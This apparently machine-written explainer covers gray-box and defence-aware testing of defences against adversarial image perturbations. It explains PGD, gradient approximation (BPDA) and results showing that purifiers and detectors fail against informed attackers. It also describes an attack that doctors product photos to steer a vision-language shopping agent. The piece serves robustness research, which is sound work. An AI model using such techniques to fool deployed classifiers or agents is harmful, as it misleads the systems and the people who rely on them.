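# Gray-box evaluation of defences against adversarial examples

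## What is a gray-box test of a defence?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an image classifier (a model that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

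Researchers have since proposed many defences, and other researchers have broken most of them, so much of the field's work is testing. A gray-box test takes relatively little computation. The tester builds attacks on the undefended model, stores them, and then counts how many of the altered inputs the defended model still gets right.

### Attacks and their limits

No defence could work without limits on the attacker, who could otherwise replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. These limits go into a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the whole defended model, including its parameters, to black-box,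 where the attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most query it. In work on images, a perturbation budget ε usually limits the attacker's capabilities. The attacker may change an image x into x′ only if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d is an agreed measure of distance.

The usual measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value in the image. Digital images commonly store each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all of those numbers at once by up to 8 each. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) gives 2/255 and 8/255 as the common choices. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, treat 8/255 as imperceptible and also test 64/255, which people can see but which leaves the objects recognisable. Real attackers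 need not keep to a norm. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models "highly limited" but use them because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

The 2014 panda paper used simple arithmetic to explain why a change of 8 steps out of 255 can matter. If a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can nudge every value in whichever direction raises the sum. Each nudge does very little, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the effects add up. Random noise of the same size has less effect because its changes mostly cancel out.

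To find the right direction for each value, the attacker uses the model's own gradient. Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label little probability. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise that loss. The fast gradient sign method, from the panda paper, does this in a single step that spends the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the main attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many smaller steps:

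$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

- $x$ is the original image, $x^{t}$ the altered image after $t$ steps, and $y$ the correct label.
- $L(\theta, x^{t}, y)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the current image.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the image: one number for every colour value, positive if raising the value would raise the loss.
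- $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each of those numbers, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero).
- $\alpha$ is the step size.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection: any value that has strayed outside the budget goes back to the nearest value inside it.

Suppose a colour value starts at 120, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value climbs through 122, 124 and 126 to 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection puts it back at 128. (The method has "descent" in its name because it is gradient descent on the negative of the loss.)

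PGD can stop at a perturbation that is only the worst in its neighbourhood, so it often starts from a random point inside the budget, and a careful tester runs it several times. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The end points were far apart but had nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated, much worse perturbations could exist, so a failed PGD run doesn't prove that the budget contains no harmful perturbation.

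### Defences and transfer

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data, which changes the model's parameters. An input transformation makes a simple change to every incoming image, such as compressing it as a JPEG or reducing the number of brightness levels, in the hope of removing the perturbation. In purification, a generative model (one that has learned what realistic data look like) rebuilds a clean version of the input. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds a little random noise to the input and then runs a diffusion model to recover the clean image. Detection leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a check that flags suspicious inputs.

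All of these defences have drawbacks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Transformations distort harmless pictures along with harmful ones. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, point out that detecting a bad input and discarding it sometimes doesn't help. For example, a self-driving car that discards a doctored stop sign still fails to stop.

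The defences also differ in what they do to the base model, the undefended model that a defence is added to. A transformation or purifier processes the input before it reaches the base model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write this as f(g(x)), where g cleans the input and f classifies it, so the defended model contains the base model f unchanged. An adversarially trained model contains no separate base model, so the natural one to use is a network of the same design with ordinary training. An attack built on the base model doesn't account for g if the defence is a transformation or purifier, and it targets parameters that the defended model doesn't have if the defence is adversarial training.

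Such an attack can still work because an adversarial example built on one model often fools another, which is called transfer. The panda paper reported that classifiers with different designs or different training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. NIST cites work suggesting that models for the same task end up with intersecting decision boundaries, the borders in the space of inputs where the predicted label changes.

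Transfer is rarely complete, though. The panda paper measured it between an ordinary network for reading handwritten digits and an adversarially trained one. Fast-gradient attacks built on the ordinary network caused an error rate of 89.4% on that network but only 19.6% on the adversarially trained one. Attacks built on the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% errors on the ordinary one. They caused only 17.9% errors on the adversarially trained network itself, slightly fewer than the attacks from the ordinary network did, even though an attacker who can see a model should do at least as well as one who cannot. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a sign that the direct attack is not working properly, which is likely here because the fast-gradient attack takes only a single step.

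A defended model may do well against attacks crafted on another model either because the defence made harmful perturbations hard to find or because the attacks transferred poorly.

### The basic protocol

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) gave an early explicit definition of the gray-box setting in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, where the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters but does not know about the defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) calls this attacker a "zero-knowledge adversary", and other work uses labels such as "non-adaptive" or "purifier-unaware". NIST uses "gray-box" more broadly, for any partial knowledge.

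1. Choose a base model and a set of test inputs with known correct labels.
2. Run one or more attacks on the base model alone, within the stated budget, and check that they do serious damage to it.
3. Freeze the results. These stored inputs are the attack bank, and nobody alters them from here on.
4. Pass the clean inputs and the attack bank through each defended model.
5. Report two accuracies for each defended model, one on the clean inputs and one on the bank. The drop in clean accuracy from the base model to the defended model is the clean cost.

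Guo and colleagues did this with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Three of their four attacks fooled the undefended model nearly every time, and the fourth, the fast gradient sign method, fooled it 80–90% of the time. The model was right on 76% of clean photographs, so no defence of this sort could be expected to score higher. Averaging the model's predictions over 30 random crops of each attacked picture raised accuracy to 40–60%. Accuracy was 30–40% with two other, more elaborate transformations, one of which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. These are gray-box figures. Athalye and colleagues later reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% with attacks designed to account for it.

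The protocol is still in use. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) evaluates purifiers on adversarial examples generated against a fixed ResNet-50 with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attack methods. The undefended classifier scores 0% on these examples, so they are clearly strong against the model they target.

Lin and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent that looks at a rendered shop page and picks one of five products. Their attacks alter the photo of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. The bank for these pages holds eight perturbations, all generated on the undefended model, and a defence is scored on each page against the perturbation that hurts it most. One version of a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer kept 85.0% accuracy on the bank and reduced accuracy on unaltered pages by 3.0 points. Because only 60 pages were attacked, the 95% interval for the 85.0% is wide,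 from 76.7% to 92.5%.

### Two versions of robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the defended model still gets right. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write accuracy under attack as an average over the test set, and a small addition to their notation brings out what is special about a gray-box test. Let $D$ be the defended model and $S$ the source model, the one on which the tester generates the attacks. Let $A_S(x_i)$ be the altered version of input $x_i$ that an attack produces when it works on $S$. The gray-box figure is then

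$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{bank}}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,D(A_S(x_i)) = y_i\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so the sum counts correct answers and the division by $n$ turns the count into a share. For a defence-aware attack, one that takes the defence under test into account, the formula becomes

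$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{aware}}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,D(A_D(x_i)) = y_i\,\big]$$

The two formulas differ only in the subscript on $A$. In the gray-box formula, the altered inputs depend only on $S$, so the tester can compute them once and reuse them for every defence. In the defence-aware formula, they depend on $D$, so the tester needs a new attack for each defence. With PGD, that attack computes the gradient through the purifier and classifier together, or through a workable approximation when the purifier has no usable gradient.

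*RobustBench* (2020) defines robust accuracy more strictly than either formula does, as the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. Any actual attack tries only some of these perturbations. If the ones it tries stay within the budget, both formulas can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it, apart from sampling error and any randomness in the defence. With a perfect attack, the defence-aware figure would equal robust accuracy and could not exceed the gray-box figure. With real attacks, the defence-aware figure can be the higher of the two, as the digit-reading networks showed.

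For example, a tester might take 100 images, build an attack bank on the base model, add a defence, and then also run a defence-aware attack under the same budget.

| Model | Inputs | Correct out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Clean | 95 |
| Base model | Attack bank | 5 |
| Defended model | Clean | 92 |
| Defended model | Attack bank | 70 |
| Defended model | Defence-aware attack | 20 |

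The base model's score of 95 on clean inputs is the baseline. Its score of 5 on the bank of adversarial examples shows that the attacks work on the model they were built for. If it had still scored 60, a defended score of 70 would be little evidence that the defence works. The defended model scores 92 on clean inputs, so the defence lowers accuracy by 3 points even when there is no attack.

The 70 is the gray-box robust accuracy. On these stored images, the defence raises accuracy from 5 to 70. That is still 22 points below the defended model's clean accuracy, so a fair number of the attacks still transfer to the defended model.

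The 20% is the robust accuracy against an attacker who knows about the defence. The 50 points between 70% and 20% are correct answers that the defended model gave only because the attacks didn't account for the defence. The defence's benefit against a fully informed attacker is the difference between 20% and 5%, because in both cases the attack had access to the whole model it was attacking. That difference is 15 points rather than 65, and a stronger defence-aware attack might reduce it further.

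## What must the attacker be assumed to know?

In the invented example, one defence scored 70% against an attacker who didn't know about it and 20% against one who did. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know which attacker the paper used. The word "gray-box" often doesn't specify this, because researchers use it for at least four different attackers.

### Four attackers called "gray-box"

In *DAFAR*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021) use "gray-box" for the attacker in the basic protocol, who knows the base model but not the defence. Their defence adds a second network, which tries to rebuild each image from the classifier's internal features, and a detector, which discards images that the network rebuilds poorly. They focus on this attacker because outsiders can rarely learn everything about packaged commercial software.

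Lin and colleagues still used this definition in November 2026. Their attacker knows the shopping agent's task and which vision-language model it runs on, but does not know the purifier. This assumption fits a seller who can download the open model behind the agent and doctor a product photo.

Other papers use "gray-box" to mean an attacker who knows the architecture (the design of the network) but not the weights (its parameters). In *Defective Convolutional Networks*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019) tried to make a classifier rely on shapes instead of fine texture by picking neurons at random in the early layers before training and permanently setting their output to zero. For the gray-box test, they trained a second copy of this defective network from different starting weights, built PGD attacks on the copy and ran them on the original. The attacker knows the defence, because the copy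 has it too. With about 30% of the neurons in those layers left working and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the network correctly classified 36.8% of the attacked images, counting only those it had classified correctly before the attack.

A third kind of attacker knows everything except a secret key, a random value that the defender draws once and keeps. Luo and colleagues came close to testing this case when they built attacks on a defective network with a different random choice of dead neurons. That choice works like a key, but their attacker also lacked the weights. Accuracy was 37.0%, almost the same as before, so keeping the choice secret barely helped once the weights were secret.

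Athalye and colleagues call an attacker "white-box" if they know everything about a defence except the random values it draws for each input. An attacker with that knowledge was enough for them to break the image-transformation defence of Guo and colleagues. They acknowledge in a footnote that the defence may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it rebuilds images from patches.

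Finally, "gray-box" can describe an attacker who sends inputs to the model and sees its outputs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, classify query attacks as gray-box and transfer attacks as black-box, and acknowledge that this departs from the usual scheme. They argue that a query attacker gets information from the target itself, while a transfer attacker learns nothing directly about it.

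That reasoning gives odd results for an attack bank. An attacker with the base model's weights counts as gray-box when the defence is a purifier, because the weights give partial knowledge of the target, but the same procedure counts as black-box when the defence is adversarial training, because those weights aren't part of the target.

### What the NIST taxonomy settles

In NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), query attacks count as black-box, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' choice. Gray-box is a range between black-box and white-box, which Vassilev and colleagues illustrate with several examples:

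- The attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.
- The attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data.
- The attacker has data from the same distribution as the training data.
- The attacker knows how the system turns raw inputs into features.

The examples don't include an attacker who knows the base model but not the defence, though such an attacker would fall within the range. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks that take account of the defence as white-box.

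The example about training data also shows how uninformative the gray-box label can be. PGD needs the model's weights but not its training data, so an attacker who runs PGD with only the weights is gray-box by this definition, even though most papers would call the attack white-box.

The taxonomy hasn't made usage more precise, either. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025), published nine months later, defines gray-box knowledge only as less than white-box and more than black-box.

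The choice of attacker can matter more than the choice of defence. The defective networks did much better when Luo and colleagues built the attacks on ordinary networks of the same design, which is the natural gray-box test for a defence that changes training. With the same attack settings and 30% of the neurons working, the defective networks were between 48% and 82% accurate, depending on the design. Luo and colleagues call this test "black-box" and use "gray-box" only for the test that gave 37%. When the attacker had the network's own weights, accuracy on one design was 2.9%, even at half the budget.

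### Listing what the attacker knows

Athalye and colleagues were already complaining in 2018 that authors kept "overloading the same word". They declined to redefine the vocabulary and listed what a defender might reveal or keep secret:

- the model's architecture and its weights;
- the training algorithm and the training data;
- randomness at test time, either the values themselves or only the distribution they come from;
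- query access if the weights are secret, and whether a query returns scores for every label or just the top label.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that any compelling threat model should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. The basic gray-box protocol falls below this minimum, since its attacker never queries the defended model and may not know that a purifier exists. The protocol can still be useful for comparing defences, but by this standard it can't support a claim of security. The paper also objects to artificially limiting the attacker's computing power, for example to fewer than several thousand attack steps.

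### When does one attacker know more than another?

A list says what each attacker knows but not which attacker knows more. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, supply an ordering, with an idea from cryptography. They represent each piece of knowledge as an information extraction oracle, an imaginary machine that the attacker can consult. One oracle returns the model's weights. Another takes an image and returns the model's scores for it, and can keep count of how many queries the attacker has left. The oracles fall into four categories:

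- **Model:** the weights, the exact architecture, a set of possible architectures, or answers to queries (scores or labels).
- **Data:** the training data, other samples from the same distribution, or unrelated data.
- **Training:** the whole training procedure, or some fact about it, such as which loss it uses.
- **Defence:** the method with its parameters, the method without its exact parameters, or a set of defences that might be in place.

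The secret-key attacker belongs to the middle case under defence, which Fenaux and Kerschbaum call partial awareness.

Oracle $O_1$ ranks above oracle $O_2$ if its owner could work out everything that $O_2$ provides. In the simplest case, this means that some efficient procedure $f$ satisfies

$$f(O_1(a)) = O_2(a) \quad \text{for every input } a,$$

and no efficient procedure works in the other direction.

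Access to a model's weights ranks above knowing its architecture and being able to query it for scores. An attacker with the weights can build the network, run any image through it and read off the scores, and can reproduce a limit of 1,000 queries by stopping after 1,000. An attacker with only the architecture and query access generally can't recover the exact weights. Enough queries would reveal the weights of a purely linear model, but infinitely many sets of weights can fit any finite number of answers from a non-linear network, and methods for stealing models recover only an approximation.

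An attacker who sees the model's scores has more information than one who sees only the chosen label, because the scores reveal the label but the label doesn't reveal the scores. For example, if the scores are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the model chose the second label, but it would also have chosen that label with scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

Neither an attacker who knows only the architecture nor one who can only query for scores can be ranked above the other, because neither can work out what the other knows. Knowing that the target is a ResNet-50 doesn't reveal how this particular ResNet-50 will score a photograph, because that depends on its weights. The scores don't reveal the architecture either, since a different network could produce the same ones.

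One attacker knows at least as much as another only if this is true in every category of knowledge. A seller who has the base model's weights but can't access the defended agent knows more about the model's internals than a rival who can query the agent but lacks the weights. However, only the rival can observe the purifier's effect. Papers could reasonably call both attackers gray-box, but neither is stronger in terms of assumed knowledge.

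The four categories sometimes overlap. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained network with attacks generated on a copy trained only on natural images. Fenaux and Kerschbaum record this attacker as knowing the original training function but nothing about the defence. But in adversarial training, the training function is the defence, so an attacker can't know one without the other. A paper on such a defence has to state whether the attacker knows the ordinary training recipe or the adversarial one.

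### How much did missing knowledge cost attackers?

Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers on attacking image classifiers, mostly from 2022 onwards, and narrowed them to 20. They recorded what each attack used and compared the error rates that the papers reported. Because a poor classifier makes errors even without an attack, they also computed a score, which is the square of the error rate under attack minus the square of the error rate on clean images. One network in the survey had an error rate of 93.8% under attack and 11.2% on clean images, which gives a score of 0.938² − 0.112² = 0.867.

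On undefended models, the best transfer attacks came close to white-box ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the best transfer attack caused 92.6% errors on average and the best white-box attack 99.96%. The transfer attacker knew the training data, the loss function, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights during training) and a set of possible architectures, but not the weights or the exact architecture.

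On ImageNet, the best transfer attack produced an error rate of 93.5%. Two others with the same information reached only 72.4% and 79.7%, so the method and the perturbation limits also mattered. An attack that used only label queries reached 99.5%, although it measured perturbations differently.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that access to the training data is critical for transfer attacks. They rely mainly on a CIFAR-10 attack that had only unrelated data and achieved an error rate of just 47.2%. This evidence is weak because the attack used a different method and targeted a custom model, and they themselves call the result unreliable.

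A better comparison in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey is between two versions of one attack on ResNet-18. The version that knew the exact architecture and had fresh data from the same distribution caused 87.0% errors. The version that had the actual training data but only a set of possible architectures caused 97.3%. This suggests that the training data helped the attack more than the exact architecture did. However, this is only one pair of results, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum marked the 87.0% figure as unreliable too because its clean accuracy was missing.

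Results on defended models are harder to interpret. The same transfer attack caused an average error rate of 42.5% across five defended CIFAR-10 networks. (Fenaux and Kerschbaum report 47.5%, but their five figures average 42.5%.) Two white-box attacks averaged 42.1% and 41.7% on about a dozen defended networks, so the transfer attack looks just as effective.

But the averages came from different networks. Four of the five in the transfer test used a defence that Athalye and colleagues had left out of their study because it claimed only black-box security. The fifth used the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and the transfer attack raised its error rate from 12.9% on clean images to 21.6%. In a separate experiment, Athalye and colleagues attacked that kind of network directly and raised the error rate to 53%. The near-tie in the averages probably reflects the choice of networks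 more than the value of knowing the weights.

The survey also leaves a large gap for gray-box testing, because none of the 83 papers used any information about a defence. The results therefore help us judge how much harder an attack becomes when the attacker doesn't know the model, but they can't show the effect of not knowing about a purifier.

Most of the transfer attacks that Fenaux and Kerschbaum studied used the target's own training function, usually to train the source model. The attack papers relied on this assumption without listing it.

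### A disclosure table

A gray-box paper could avoid most of this confusion with a six-row table. The entries should describe what the attack actually used, because an attack that ignores the available training data doesn't test the effect of having that data. Here are the entries for the DAFAR test and for the defective network whose attacker had the wrong set of dead neurons.

| What did the attacker have? | DAFAR | Defective network |
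|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, of the base model | No |
| Architecture | Yes, of the base model | Yes |
| Training method and data | Method yes, data not stated | Both |
| Defence method | No | Yes |
| Defence parameters, keys and random values | No | No, the choice of dead neurons was secret |
| Queries to the defended model (how many, scores or labels) | None | None |

Both papers call their attacker gray-box, but neither attacker knows everything the other does. The first has weights that the second lacks, but only the second knows about the defence.

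Putting both defences in one results table could mislead readers because the attackers differ. If the table listed 80% for a DAFAR-style detector (an invented figure) and the measured 37% for the defective network, the detector would seem far better. But defective networks scored from 48% to 82% when the attacks came from ordinary networks, so the difference in attackers could account for most or all of the 43-point gap.

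Entries that have an order allow a limited comparison. Suppose defence X keeps 60% accuracy against one attacker, and defence Y keeps 50% against another who knows less, with the same images and budget. If both attackers make the best possible use of what they know, X would keep at least 60% against Y's attacker too, so X is better against that attacker. If X had scored 50% and Y 60%, we couldn't tell which defence was better, because X faced the better-informed attacker.

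Real attackers don't make the best use of what they know. In the survey, two white-box attacks on what appears to be the same adversarially trained network caused error rates of 21.3% and 47.0%. The stronger attack also used the training loss, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum doubt that this explains the difference and think the weaker attack made poor use of its information. Two papers that ran different attacks may therefore not be comparable even when they list the same attacker knowledge, and it is safer to rerun both defences against the same attacks.

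## How much robustness is lost when the attacker knows the defence?

An attacker who knows about a defence can still use the same altered images as one who doesn't, so the extra knowledge can't make the best available attack worse. A defence's gray-box robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy against an informed attacker, given the same images and budget. A defence with 30% robust accuracy on the attack bank can have at most 30% against the informed attacker. One with 90% on the bank might have 85% or 0% against the informed attacker, so that accuracy has to be measured.

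### When the bound seems to fail

The argument assumes that the informed attacker uses whichever attack works better on each image. With $S$ as the source model and $D$ as the defended model, that attacker leaves the defence with

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{best}}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[D(A_S(x_i)) = y_i\big],\; \mathbf{1}\big[D(A_D(x_i)) = y_i\big]\Big) \;\le\; \mathrm{RA}_{\text{bank}}(D)$$

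Each minimum is 1 only if the defended model classifies the image correctly under both attacks. Suppose the model classifies 70 of 100 images correctly under the bank and 75 under a poorly tuned defence-aware attack. If it classifies only 60 correctly under both, the accuracy to report is 60%. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring any set of attacks this way, using the most effective attack on each image.

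Papers usually report the two attacks separately, so the score under a weak defence-aware attack can be higher than the gray-box score, as with the digit-reading networks in the panda paper. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. It tests a defence that compresses and decompresses each photograph before passing it to a classifier. With the learned compression model Hyperprior and a budget of 8/255, the system classified 27.2% of images correctly when the attacks were computed using only the classifier. Under PGD with full access to the compression model, it classified 78.7% correctly, the same as on clean images.

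Replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers made almost no difference to the attack, so those gradients were useless to it. Räber and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients instead, which reduced accuracy to 0.02%. The gray-box bound of 27.2% was therefore correct, and the 78.7% was the result of a faulty attack.

### Early defences that failed

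The input transformations of Guo and colleagues did even better in a later experiment than in the basic test. Guo and colleagues retrained classifiers on transformed images and tested them against attacks generated using an ordinary ResNet-50. They call this test black-box because the attacker lacked the retrained weights. Their best combination of transformations and classifier scored 75% on clean images and between 70% and 72% under the four attacks.

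They expected their two most elaborate transformations to resist informed attackers too, because both involve random choices and neither has a gradient that is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues got around both obstacles. A transformation g is supposed to return an image close to the one it received, so an attacker can pretend, when computing gradients, that it changed nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

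The attack sends the current image $\hat{x}$ through the real transformation and the classifier $f$, but computes the gradient through the classifier only, a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. For random transformations, the attacker also averages the gradient over many random draws, which favours perturbations that work whatever the draw.

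The strongest transformations had kept over 60% accuracy against perturbations whose Euclidean length was about 1% of the image's. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0% with perturbations of the same size.

The break also overturned a ranking in which Guo and colleagues had placed their transformations above a network that another group had adversarially trained on attacks from several models. Against the DeepFool attack, a combination of transformations kept 51.5% accuracy and the trained network only 1.8%. But the attacks on the trained network targeted the whole defence, while those on Guo and colleagues' defence ignored the transformations, which they acknowledge favoured their defence. The 50-point lead depended on this advantage, since an attacker who knew about the transformations could reduce their accuracy to 0% with a much smaller perturbation than the comparison used.

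Detectors had similar problems. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten of them. They first attacked the classifier alone, then the classifier and detector together, and in some cases also a copy of the detector that they had trained on separate data. Even when the attacker didn't know about the detector, six of the ten did significantly worse than their designers had believed, because the designers had tested them with weak attacks. One detector caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack that still ignored the detector, it caught 81% while flagging 28% of harmless images.

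When the attacker knew the defence, the attack nearly always succeeded, so Carlini and Wagner mostly report the size of the perturbation it needed. The table shows four defences on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Without any defence, the average perturbation had a Euclidean length of 2.05.

| Defence (MNIST) | Attacks stopped when the attacker is unaware | Average perturbation needed when the attacker is aware |
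|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label in the classifier | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | 98% | 2.31 |
| Blurring the image | 80% | no increase |
| Random switching-off of neurons | 75% | 3.68 |

The defence with the lowest score in the middle column was the hardest to beat. It runs the classifier many times, with different neurons switched off, and flags any input on which the predictions disagree. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. After they changed the loss the attack minimised, 98% got through. If they had stopped at the first attempt, they would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness. They still judged it the only one of the ten defences that they hadn't completely broken, although on CIFAR-10 the perturbations that beat it were invisible.

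### The NIPS 2017 competition

A researcher who tests their own defence has little reason to attack it hard. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain ran to try to fix this. Some teams submitted programs that alter images, and others submitted classifiers meant to resist them. An attack program received an image and a limit on how much it could change each pixel, but it could not query the defences. The organisers ran all the attacks on 5,000 secret photographs, with limits of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, and then ran every defence on every attack's output. The final round had 156 attack submissions and 107 defences.

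The competition in effect built a large attack bank from many independent sources, which is a harder test than a bank from one source model. However, no attack took account of any particular defence. The winning defence, from a team at Tsinghua University, classified 95.3% of the attacked images correctly on average.

The winner was already weaker than that average suggests, scoring 11.8% against the attack that hurt it most. The highest worst-case score, 53.6%, belonged to the defence that finished 24th.

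The winner was a denoiser, a network that estimates the perturbation and subtracts it before the image reaches the classifier. Its designers trained it so that the classifier would respond to the cleaned image as it does to the original, unperturbed image. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) claim robustness to "white-box" attacks, but they concede in a footnote that these are really oblivious attacks, in which the attacker had access to the classifier but ignored the denoiser.

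Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. They needed no new technique because the denoiser has usable gradients and no randomness. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the smallest in the competition, accuracy fell to 0%, and the attacker could produce any chosen wrong label every time.

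The two results concern slightly different systems. The competition entry averaged four defended models, while Athalye and Carlini attacked the version that the designers had released. Averaging is unlikely to have made the defence withstand the attack, though, because Athalye and colleagues note that combinations of defences are usually not much stronger than their strongest member.

### Recent purifiers, tested both ways

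Some recent papers report both scores for several defences, which makes it possible to check rankings as well as levels.

*FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compares seven purifiers on CIFAR-10, each placed in front of the same classifier. Four of them, DiffPure and its relatives GDMP, LM and ADBM, came from other groups. The other three are versions of the paper's own method, also called FlowPure, which learns a continuous path from one kind of image to another. Two versions were trained to turn attacked images into clean ones, one using PGD examples and the other using Carlini–Wagner (CW) examples. The third was trained without attacked images and, much like DiffPure, mixes random noise into the image and then removes it.

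In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) tested one purifier at three radii. The purifier searches near the incoming image for a more typical one, and the radius limits how far it may move. Räber and colleagues tested eight compression models on ImageNet. Two of them, MRIC and CRDR, have a realism setting, which controls how much plausible detail the model fills in to make the result look like a natural photograph.

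All the gray-box figures below come from PGD on the classifier alone. The defence-aware figures come from DiffHammer (a recent attack designed for diffusion purifiers) in the first study, from BPDA in the second and from the most damaging of several attacks in the third. The second and third studies used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Study | Defence | Clean (%) | Gray-box (%) | Defence-aware (%) | Rank, gray-box → aware |
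|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaert and colleagues | FlowPure, trained on PGD | 96.0 | 92.2 | 1.2 | 1 → 6 |
| | GDMP | 92.4 | 91.5 | 33.8 | 2 → 3 |
| | DiffPure | 90.0 | 89.1 | 40.6 | 3 → 2 |
| | ADBM | 91.9 | 89.1 | 32.4 | 4 → 4 |
| | FlowPure, random noise | 89.6 | 88.8 | 43.1 | 5 → 1 |
| | FlowPure, trained on CW | 96.0 | 87.3 | 1.1 | 6 → 7 |
| | LM | 82.9 | 67.6 | 12.6 | 7 → 5 |
| Hoang and colleagues | Radius 2 | 91.2 | 87.9 | 48.2 | 1 → 3 |
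| | Radius 2.5 | 88.5 | 86.7 | 63.4 | 2 → 2 |
| | Radius 3 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 3 → 1 |
| Räber and colleagues | JPEG | 70.3 | 60.8 | 0.2 | 1 → 7 |
| | ELIC | 60.0 | 57.6 | 5.0 | 2 → 6 |
| | MRIC, high realism | 63.1 | 57.4 | 21.1 | 3 → 2 |
| | CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 57.4 | 21.2 | 4 → 1 |
| | HiFiC | 61.5 | 56.8 | 6.7 | 5 → 5 |
| | MRIC, low realism | 52.8 | 49.4 | 12.2 | 6 → 3 |
| | CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.1 | 8.6 | 7 → 4 |
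| | Hyperprior | 78.7 | 27.2 | 0.0 | 8 → 8 |

Every defence lost accuracy when the attacker knew about it, by between 15 and 91 percentage points. In all three studies, the defence that did best in the gray-box test finished last or next to last against the informed attacker. Among the seven purifiers, 10 of the 21 pairs changed order between the two tests. Among the compression models, 14 of the 28 pairs did, which is the average for a random reordering. In PurSAMERE, the order reversed completely.

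Some of these swaps mean little, because DiffPure and the random-noise version of FlowPure are nearly tied in both tests, and Collaert and colleagues ran the informed attack on samples of only 512 images. The ranking also changed less on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where 5 of 21 pairs changed order. But the PGD-trained FlowPure's fall from 92% to 1% is far too large to be noise.

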